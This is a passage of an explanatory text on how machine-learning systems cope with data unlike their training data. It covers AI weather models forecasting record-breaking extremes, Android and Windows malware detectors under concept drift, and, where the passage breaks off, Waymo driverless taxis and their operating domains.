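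Because no one can measure the starting conditions exactly, forecasters often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each represent one possible future. If 10 of 50 forecasts break a temperature record, the estimated chance of breaking it is 20%. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three of the best-known AI models, each produce a single forecast, but newer ones such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce ensembles.

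The equations in a physics-based weather model still apply when a storm breaks the historical record, so the model can in principle produce a storm stronger than any recorded. An AI model learns only from the storms in its training data, and it is an open question whether it can forecast a stronger one. Researchers study this using "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

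### Taking the strongest cyclones out of training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI model that gives single forecasts, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured each storm's strength by its lowest air pressure, which falls as a cyclone strengthens. A cut-off of 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They ran each version of the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with minimum pressures below 970 hPa.

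| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones, also about a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific only (two training sets) | Some skill in that ocean, but less than with all the data |

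For each of the five training sets, the team trained five networks from different random starting values, so that the result would not depend on one poor set of starting values. The second row of the table is a control that rules out the smaller amount of data as the reason for the failure in the third row.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. When the model's training data included strong cyclones, almost all of the 255 forecasts reached Category 5. When the training data left them out, every forecast had the storm weaken at first and its pressure then stay above 980 hPa. The model trained without strong cyclones also predicted weakening, back towards the pressures in its training data, when the team started forecasts after a storm's pressure had already fallen below the 988 hPa cut-off. An emergency planner using this model would have received a forecast of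 a moderate storm with no warning that it was unreliable.

The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. The version trained without strong cyclones did as well as the full version on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. It could predict the tracks because the winds that steer a cyclone extend over a large area and are not rare.

The partial transfer between oceans suggests that the model needed training examples of strong storms that work in the same way as those it was tested on. Its training data still included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but they didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the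 version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version.

This is good evidence that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, but a real record may exceed the previous one by much less. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, though they expect other AI models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a later experiment with StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 storms from the initial rainfall of each one. Many of these were as long and intense as the withheld storms. However, the developers also told the model that each storm should be extreme, which a forecaster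 would not know in advance. The experiment shows that a network can generate storms more extreme than those it trained on, but not that it can forecast when one will happen.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In the ERA5 data, rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Yet GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm.

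Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider two ways the models could have succeeded: by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by learning from equally strong or stronger storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many such storms across the Northern Hemisphere, caused by the same kind of weather system and with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. The Dubai storm was therefore unprecedented for the region but not in the training data. A global gray swan would have to exceed every similar event anywhere in the data.

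To find out which explanation was right, the team took similar storms outside the Dubai area, capped their rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. They left Dubai's own rainfall records unchanged, so a model that had extrapolated from local storms should have kept its skill. Instead, its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressure patterns remained good.

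This is strong evidence that GraphCast uses rainfall from other regions when it forecasts rain in Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data withheld strong examples and also trained the model to predict at most 30 mm of rain from powerful storms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clearer test would be to remove the stronger storms and train the model from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

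The researchers also found large errors for storms well within the range of the training data. For the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. These forecasts were too low partly because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Training also discourages sharp peaks, because a heavy shower forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the model predicted it and one where it fell. A forecast that is too low therefore doesn't prove that the event was outside the range of the training data.

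### The case for physics-based models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, systematically counted record-breaking events rather than studying single storms. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records to beat. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, although one heatwave can count many times in neighbouring cells.

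Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking events at almost every lead time, with its biggest advantage in the first few days. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. The AI models also predicted too few records.

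To rule out other explanations, the team repeated the comparison for 2018 and for cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and got the same result. HRES still did better when they raised and lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts, so that a model with muted peaks could get credit for picking the right days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws let HRES go beyond them. They tested only single forecasts, but expected AI ensembles to have similar problems because the ensembles learn from the same data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. According to Physics World, the team has since begun testing ensembles.

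### Why a mean forecast mutes extremes

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single run of a physical model, which can fall above or below that mean.

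Suppose a town's temperature record is 41°C, and ten outcomes are equally likely for Thursday, with highs of 35, 36, 36, 37, 38, 38, 39, 40, 42 and 43°C. The mean is 38.4°C, so a forecast that predicts the mean perfectly shows no record, even though there is a 20% chance of one. If the high is 42 or 43°C, the forecast is too low by 3.6 or 4.6 degrees, respectively.

The error grows with the margin by which an event breaks the previous record, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though the forecast has no cap. Its errors average zero over all ten futures, and the bias appears only when someone selects the record days. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point and conclude that growing underprediction alone does not show that a model cannot extrapolate.

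Averaging explains the muted forecasts better than it explains why HRES had smaller errors. In the example, the typical error (root mean square) on record days is 4.1 degrees for the mean and 4.8 degrees for one of the ten futures picked at random. HRES must therefore have done better than a random pick. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS-ENS mean more than 80% of the time. They see this as a natural result of comparing a single run with a mean, but HRES's higher resolution may also have helped.

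The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues mostly evaluated the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead evaluated all the models against the same reference. For temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors when that reference was ERA5, but HRES did when it was ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

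Zhang and colleagues' methods also give a reason to doubt that unfamiliar weather is the full explanation. The operational version of GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the record events of the 2020 test year, but it still had larger errors on those events than HRES.

Forecasts that underestimate extremes can still contain useful information about them. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) proposed converting single forecasts from AI and physics-based models into probabilities in the same way before comparing them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied this method to extremes and reported that the AI forecasts often contained more information about them than those of HRES, a physics-based model. However, the study fitted the conversion to the same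 data it used for scoring, so the AI models' advantage might be smaller for new record-breaking events.

### Scoring ensembles on heat records

Comparing ensembles avoids setting a mean against a single run, but it needs a score that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives the record a 20% chance averages 0.16 over many such days. Always saying 0% averages 0.20, and always saying 100% averages 0.80. But on record days alone, the forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score, so researchers need to score the other days as well.

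Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles' forecasts of heat over land in 2022 with those of IFS-ENS. They also included a version of IFS-ENS with a standard statistical correction based on its past errors, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. The table shows results for record heat, judged against ECMWF's analysis. The first row covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the other rows cover forecasts three days ahead.

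| | IFS-ENS | IFS-ENS, corrected | WeatherGen (operational GenCast) | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over IFS-ENS | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Observed records for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

Some misses are unavoidable because, even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, about 2% of all outcomes would be above the highest member. The share would be larger on record days, which are unusually hot. IFS-ENS missed far more than the AI ensembles. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, the temperature was above all 50 members even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

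The corrected version missed about as few records as the AI models, so many of the raw ensemble's misses came from forecasts that were too cool or too narrow. A simple correction can fix those errors without any new ability to predict extremes. But the corrected version predicted too many records, about 1.4 for each one that occurred. The AI ensembles predicted nearly the right number and had better Brier scores.

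The choice of reference data again affects the result. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost their advantage at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used temperatures from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the station records, meaning that every member forecast too low a temperature, and IFS-ENS missed 62–63%. The AI models still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

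### Whether 2022 was a fair test year

The test would be unfair if the AI models had trained on the weather of 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues state that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts had trained only on data through 2021. But *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the model's method under the name FGN, reports that the developers used 2022 as the validation year, to check the model while they were still designing it, and kept 2023 for the final test. Design choices that happened to suit 2022 could make the results for that year look slightly too good, so 2023 would have been a cleaner test.

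Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the maximum for 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been no hotter than days from 2018 to 2021 in its training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by setting the limits for records from 1979–2021 data. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with IFS-ENS on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score covers both the chance of a record and its size. All four AI models scored better than IFS-ENS on temperature records two days ahead when evaluated against ERA5, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold.

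For heat, much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record occurred. In cases that did break a record, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 3% worse than those of IFS-ENS. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can predict records. The results for cold are better evidence of that ability. For the deepest cold records, all four AI models did better on the records that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of IFS-ENS.

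The heat advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, but only 28 cases remained at the highest threshold, some probably from the same heatwave. For wind, three of the AI models beat IFS-ENS at the record threshold, while a small version of GenCast did 29% worse two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 lost its advantage on the most extreme winds in longer forecasts.

### Cyclones in 2025

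In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the AI ensemble FGN gave the storm's true location a higher probability than IFS-ENS did. They started with 53 storms and kept those that enough members of every ensemble had predicted.

FGN still underestimated peak winds, and its uncertainty estimates were not always reliable. IFS-ENS had a smaller average wind error, although the researchers measured that error against ECMWF's analysis, which comes from the same family of models. Better track forecasts are also weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks well but got the strength badly wrong.

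The forecast winds are probably too weak partly because ERA5, which is used as training data, also underestimates them. A newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Better data seems to fix much of the problem for strong storms, but this result does not show how the model would perform on a cyclone stronger than any in that database.

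### Making extreme events to test on

Real record-breaking events are scarce, so researchers have started to simulate extreme events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would turn it west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The pressure in the storm they found fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes produced a similar storm.

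A storm found by this search can help a city plan for a bad case, but it comes with no estimate of how likely it is. It is also a poor reference for testing another model, because the search used a coarse model that combines physics with a learned component and cannot resolve the core of a hurricane. Another model that predicted a weaker storm from the same starting conditions might be right.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, found a way to simulate rare heatwaves and estimate their probabilities. They ran 400 simulations in a simplified physics-based climate model and used an AI model to forecast which ones were heading towards a heatwave. At regular intervals they copied those runs and stopped others, tracking how this changed the odds. Their estimates matched those from 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for extremely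 rare heatwaves. The AI model alone gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves expected about once a decade.

The physics-based model generates every heatwave in this method, so researchers can compare an AI forecast with a known outcome. They could train an AI model on the milder events and test it on the worst, or check whether giving the worst cases more weight in training helps. The results would apply to the simplified climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely its extremes match real ones.

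### Which claims survive

The results of Zhang and colleagues still hold for the single forecasts they tested, which underestimate extremes and predict too few records. A heat warning based on one such forecast is likely to understate the temperature when a record is broken. The broader claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records no longer holds for temperature. AI ensembles have done so, often better than IFS-ENS, though the evidence comes mainly from one year. The case for relying on AI alone is much weaker for extreme winds.

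These findings do not contradict the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, because breaking a local record is a different test. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event can be unprecedented in one place but not in a global training set. Weather can also be unfamiliar without breaking a record. In Dubai, neither the northward wind nor the humidity was unprecedented, but the combination was. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have limits beyond their training data. Their results show only that any such limits did not make the AI ensembles worse than IFS-ENS at forecasting heat records in 2022.

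Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a regional physics-based model. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecast came from a physics-based model.

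## Malware detectors against attackers who keep changing

People who write malicious software, or malware, react to the programs that catch it. Most of them want money, and they earn it only while their software goes unnoticed. As Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, this gives them a reason to keep changing whatever a detector relies on, and that reason grows stronger as the detector catches more malware.

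### How a detector learns

A detector learns from files labeled malicious or harmless. DREBIN, a 2014 detector for Android phones that researchers still use for comparison, classifies an app without running it. It checks the app's files for features such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code, and records each feature as present or absent. Training gives every feature a weight, and DREBIN flags an app when the sum of the weights of its features exceeds a threshold. DeepDrebin, a later detector, feeds the same features into a neural network.

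The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. In many Android studies, an app counts as malicious if at least four products flag it and as harmless if none do. Researchers discard the apps in between, so their test sets leave out many of the most doubtful cases.

Features that separate malware from harmless apps one year may fail the next. Attackers can disguise the parts of an app that revealed it as malware, or write a new family of malware (a group of related variants) with the same features as harmless apps. The arrival of such a family is concept shift, a rise in the share of malware is label shift, and a known technique becoming more common is covariate shift. Barbero and colleagues note that it is very hard to tell how much error each kind causes, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift. Harmless apps also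 change as Android gains new functions and developers start using them.

Better features would help, but no fixed list of them is likely to be enough, because the same behaviour, such as reading the phone's contacts, can be normal in a messaging app and suspicious in a torch app.

### Three rules for a fair test

By 2018, some published Android detectors had F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines the detection rate with the positive predictive value (PPV), which security papers call recall and precision:

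F1 = 2 × PPV × detection rate / (PPV + detection rate)

F1 is always closer to the lower of PPV and detection rate when the two differ. A detector with a PPV of 0.90 and a detection rate of 0.30 has an F1 of 0.45, although the ordinary average is 0.60. The formula does not include harmless apps that the detector correctly leaves alone.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, which they presented at a security conference in 2019, argued that such scores came from tests unlike real use. They proposed three rules:

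- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They ran DREBIN and another detector, MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 to measure the effect of breaking the first two rules. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

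| How the researchers chose the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, with all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row follows all the rules. In a random split, the training data probably include at least one member of every malware family in the test data, so the detector mostly has to recognise variants of malware it was trained on, whereas in real use some families are new.

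Mixing periods also inflates the score by letting the detector separate apps by age. If only the harmless apps are recent enough to use a new Android function, that function alone distinguishes them from the malware. This is a shortcut like the lettering on the Covid-19 X-rays.

The effect of the malware share in the test data is clearest for detectors trained on data that was 90% malware. Tested on later apps with a realistic 10% malware, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.45 and MaMaDroid 0.30. When the researchers removed harmless apps from the test data until 90% of it was malware, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. The detectors caught the same malicious apps in both tests, but their PPV (the share of flagged apps that are malware) rose because malware was more common. An F1 of about 0.95 on the second test is no evidence of skill, because a program that flagged every app would score 0.95.

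The 10% figure is uncertain, since the estimates behind it range from 6% to 18.8%. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the paper in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from five years. They kept the figure but warned against treating it as a universal benchmark. Among desktop software downloads, for example, most files are malicious.

### One number for two years of scores

A detector tested over many months has many F1 scores. To compare detectors more easily, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed Area Under Time (AUT). It joins the monthly scores with straight lines and takes the average height of the result. For N monthly scores f₁ to f_N:

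AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_N−1 + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in its first four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is their mean, 0.75. A detector that scored 0.75 every month would have the same AUT, even though it would be the better choice for a fifth month.

Over the 24 test months, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. A company that replaces its model every quarter could reasonably choose DREBIN despite its lower AUT. Researchers therefore need to publish monthly scores alongside the AUT.

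### Lucky dates

Under the three rules, researchers can still choose which years to train and test on. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. For each of four pairs of consecutive years, they trained five detectors on apps from the first year and tested them on apps from the second. The table shows the AUT of three of these detectors on the dataset that Barbero and colleagues assembled.

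| Training year and test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In a test on 2018 data alone, MalScan would have ranked first of the five detectors, although it was far behind DREBIN in every other year. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and propose reporting the average and spread of results across several splits.

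By that standard, DREBIN is slightly ahead of DeepDrebin and steadier. But its 0.02 lead is small compared with either detector's spread, and it comes from only four splits. On a second dataset, APIGraph, DeepDrebin leads instead, 0.90 to 0.88. The evidence does not show that either is better in general.

All five detectors also scored higher on APIGraph than on the first dataset, although both datasets follow the three rules and the comparison covered the same years. One likely reason is that APIGraph took its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from VirusShare, a malware collection. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless and malicious apps from different app stores and got an F1 of 0.90. When they swapped the stores in the test data, the F1 fell to 0.08, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the store. A version trained only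 on Google Play apps, which couldn't use the store to tell malware from harmless apps, still scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps but only 0.27 on apps from other stores.

### How fast detectors decay

Newer datasets cover longer periods and more file types. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and trained four standard models on the apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which, like the newer sepsis model, uses gradient-boosted trees.

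| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (months left out of training) | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The model missed far more malware and raised fewer false alarms. Unlike the sepsis model at Michigan, a detector that degrades this way produces fewer alerts, so its users see no sign of a problem until an infection does visible damage.

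The F1 scores for the last period exaggerate the decay because the dataset contains so little malware from those years. Malware makes up about 37% of the dataset overall, but the researchers found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025. Each year still counts equally in the average. At a false alarm rate of 1.3%, the 44,640 harmless apps from 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have an F1 of only about 0.07. The share of malware that a detector misses is better evidence because it does not depend on how common malware is, though the 2025 figure is based on only those 23 apps.

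F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. A model's age alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it still works.

Malware detectors can perform much better over a few months. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files. They trained a LightGBM model on one year of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks, where its AUROC was 0.997. This is consistent with the LAMDA results, since a model can work well for three months and fail after three years. But half of the test files were malware by design, so we can infer little from the high scores about how many alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

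Joyce and colleagues also looked for malware that the model handled badly. They measured performance with PR AUC, the area under the curve that plots positive predictive value against detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of malware in the data.

PR AUC was 0.997 on the full test set, 0.90 for 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data, and 0.57 for 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. Part of both drops is due to the low share of malware in the comparisons, only about 1% for the new families and 2% for the initially missed files. This difference in share cannot explain why the score was lower for the missed files than for the new families, since a higher share of malware should raise it.

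The initially missed files came from the whole collection period, including the year used for training, so the low score on them reflects how well they evade detection more than how new they are. Some malware may be even harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it when they checked again at least 30 days later, so any malware still undetected then would count as harmless in their data.

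### Unreliable dates and missing reactions

A time split is reliable only if its dates are accurate. Windows programs contain a timestamp meant to record when they were compiled, but nothing ensures that it is correct. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared the timestamps of 2.9 million files in EMBER2024 with the dates on which VirusTotal first received them. The median gap was about seven months for harmless files and more than eight years for malicious ones.

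In the training data, 45% of malicious files and 24% of harmless ones had timestamps that were clearly wrong. These were zero, later than the file's first appearance, outside a plausible range of years, or identical in at least 1,000 files. Attackers falsify timestamps to mislead investigators, but ordinary developers also replace them, for example so that building the same program twice gives identical files.

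Raff and Kapoor then tried to predict when each file first appeared. Their best model was off by an average of 149 days in a collection that spans only 64 weeks. Guessing a date near the middle would have done about as well. None of their methods produced a useful chronological order, so researchers without access to VirusTotal's dates cannot reliably follow the first TESSERACT rule for Windows files. Those dates record only when a file reached VirusTotal, and some antivirus companies may have seen it months earlier.

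Android app dates have similar problems. Attackers can easily change an app's creation date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date on which an app store published the app. Pendlebury and colleagues used creation dates, but they checked 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's records and found that the dates matched, so date errors probably don't undermine their main result.

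Even with accurate dates, time splits are a fairly optimistic test of any detector that becomes widely used, because they measure only the changes that happened without it. Attackers in 2016 were trying to evade the defences of 2016. A detector that does well against their malware in a later experiment may do worse once it protects millions of phones and attackers start studying it.

### Retraining and choosing what to label

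Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of slowing the decay. They again trained DREBIN on 2014 and tested it on the next two years.

| Response | AUT | Apps that needed a label | Apps set aside for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining every month on all new apps | 0.82 | 71,988 | 0 |
| Retraining every month on the least certain 1% | 0.71 | 709 | 0 |
| Retraining every month on the least certain 10% | 0.80 | 7,189 | 0 |
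| Declining to judge low-confidence cases | 0.72 | 0 | 10,283 |

Retraining on everything gives one of the best scores, but DREBIN still falls short of the 0.91 from the random split. This retraining also needs about 100 labels a day, which cover only a sample of the apps released. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. Antivirus verdicts are easier to get, but they can take about a year to settle, so a model retrained every month would learn partly from labels that later turn out to be wrong. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining only after detecting drift gave similar accuracy with fewer rounds.

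Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative apps, which in this experiment were those the model was least certain about. Labelling 1% of the apps achieved more than half of the gain from labelling all of them, and labelling 10% achieved about nine-tenths. Of the options in the table, active learning gives the most improvement for the labelling effort. However, the model may confidently misclassify new malware that closely resembles harmless apps, and then nobody will be asked to label it.

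*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. Labelling just 1% of them would take 100 labels a day, more than the average company's estimated capacity.

Developers can adjust a detector without new labels by changing the share of malware in its training data. Pendlebury and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 25% by leaving out some of the harmless apps. DREBIN then missed 2,815 malicious apps over the two years instead of 3,851, but its false alarms rose from 965 to 2,156. Its AUT increased only from 0.58 to 0.62, so the change mainly helps people who consider missed malware worse than false alarms.

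### Declining to judge

A detector can also leave an app unclassified and set it aside for a person or a slower analysis. The simplest version does this whenever the model's confidence is low. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this version, which helped DREBIN but lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. A model's confidence can be badly wrong on apps unlike its training data, which are the cases that matter here.

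Transcend, a method from 2017, instead measures how unusual an app is compared with earlier apps of the class the detector has chosen. Suppose the detector classifies a new app as harmless. Transcend scores how poorly the app fits the harmless class, with apps close to the boundary with malware fitting worse. It then calculates the share of known harmless apps that fit at least as poorly, which is 0.02 if 2 out of 100 do. If the share is below a threshold set in advance, Transcend rejects the classification and sets the app aside. The calculation comes from conformal prediction, a way of attaching confidence levels to predictions.

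The original test was too easy. Its developers simulated drift by joining two different datasets, and Barbero and colleagues found that this made the features change much more abruptly than they do in practice. They built faster versions, called Transcendent, and tested them with DREBIN on real apps, using apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 to 2018 for testing. Without rejection, the AUT was between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps that the three new versions did not reject, it was between 0.76 and 0.95. Using DREBIN's own confidence to decide which apps to reject gave at most 0.53.

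These scores exclude the hardest apps, so they are not comparable with the scores for retraining. Whether users are safer depends on what happens to the rejected apps. In two of the three versions, DREBIN would have missed every malicious app that the method rejected, which shows that the method was rejecting the right malware. But F1 does not count harmless apps that a detector judges correctly, so the result does not show how many harmless apps reviewers would have had to check unnecessarily.

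The method rejected about 26 apps a day, or roughly a fifth of the sample. At that rate, 10,000 daily submissions would produce 2,000 rejections, far more than 80 manual reviews could cover. Rejecting apps also does not update the model, so the number of rejections grew each year as the malware moved further from the training data. Two of the versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, which gives a team more time to prepare a new model but does not remove the need for one.

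Updating a detector without human labels is risky. DroidEvolver, another Android detector, updates itself using its own predictions as labels. In the test by Barbero and colleagues, this kept its performance stable for most of two years, but performance got much worse in the last four months as wrong predictions became training data and led to more wrong predictions.

A more promising approach is to label the rejected apps, so that each review both settles a doubtful case and helps update the model. McFadden and colleagues trained a single system to classify an app as harmless or malicious or refer it to a person, with a penalty for unnecessary referrals. They tested it on two datasets with two sets of features each. When it could not refer any apps, its AUT was on average 0.05 higher than the best alternative's, ranging from 0.04 lower to 0.10 higher. The lowest result came from a newer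 dataset, with apps from 2021 to 2023, where the system did better than the best alternative only when it could refer more apps to people.

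## Driverless taxis in floods, blackouts and closed lanes

A security team can set aside a doubtful app until someone has time to examine it. A driverless taxi can also refer a doubtful situation to a person, but while it waits it has to drive on, slow down or stop, and any of these may be dangerous. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran into this problem repeatedly between late 2025 and November 2026. Its taxis crash far less often than human drivers, but they blocked streets during a power cut, drove on towards deep flood water, moved past stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes.

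### Where the taxis may drive and how they get help

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of automation. At this level, the software does all the driving without human supervision, but only within its operating domain, a set of conditions that can specify areas, types of road, speeds and weather. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist.

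An operating domain limits dataset shift by keeping cars out of conditions that the company has not tested well enough. This works only if someone knows in advance where those conditions will occur, or if the car detects them in time.

Inside the domain, sensors and recognition software identify the road, other vehicles and signs. Prediction software then estimates what other road users will do next, and planning software chooses a path and speed, often by weighing one hazard against another. In unusual situations, the car can contact Waymo's remote assistance staff. Waymo says they give the car more information about its surroundings while the software continues to drive.

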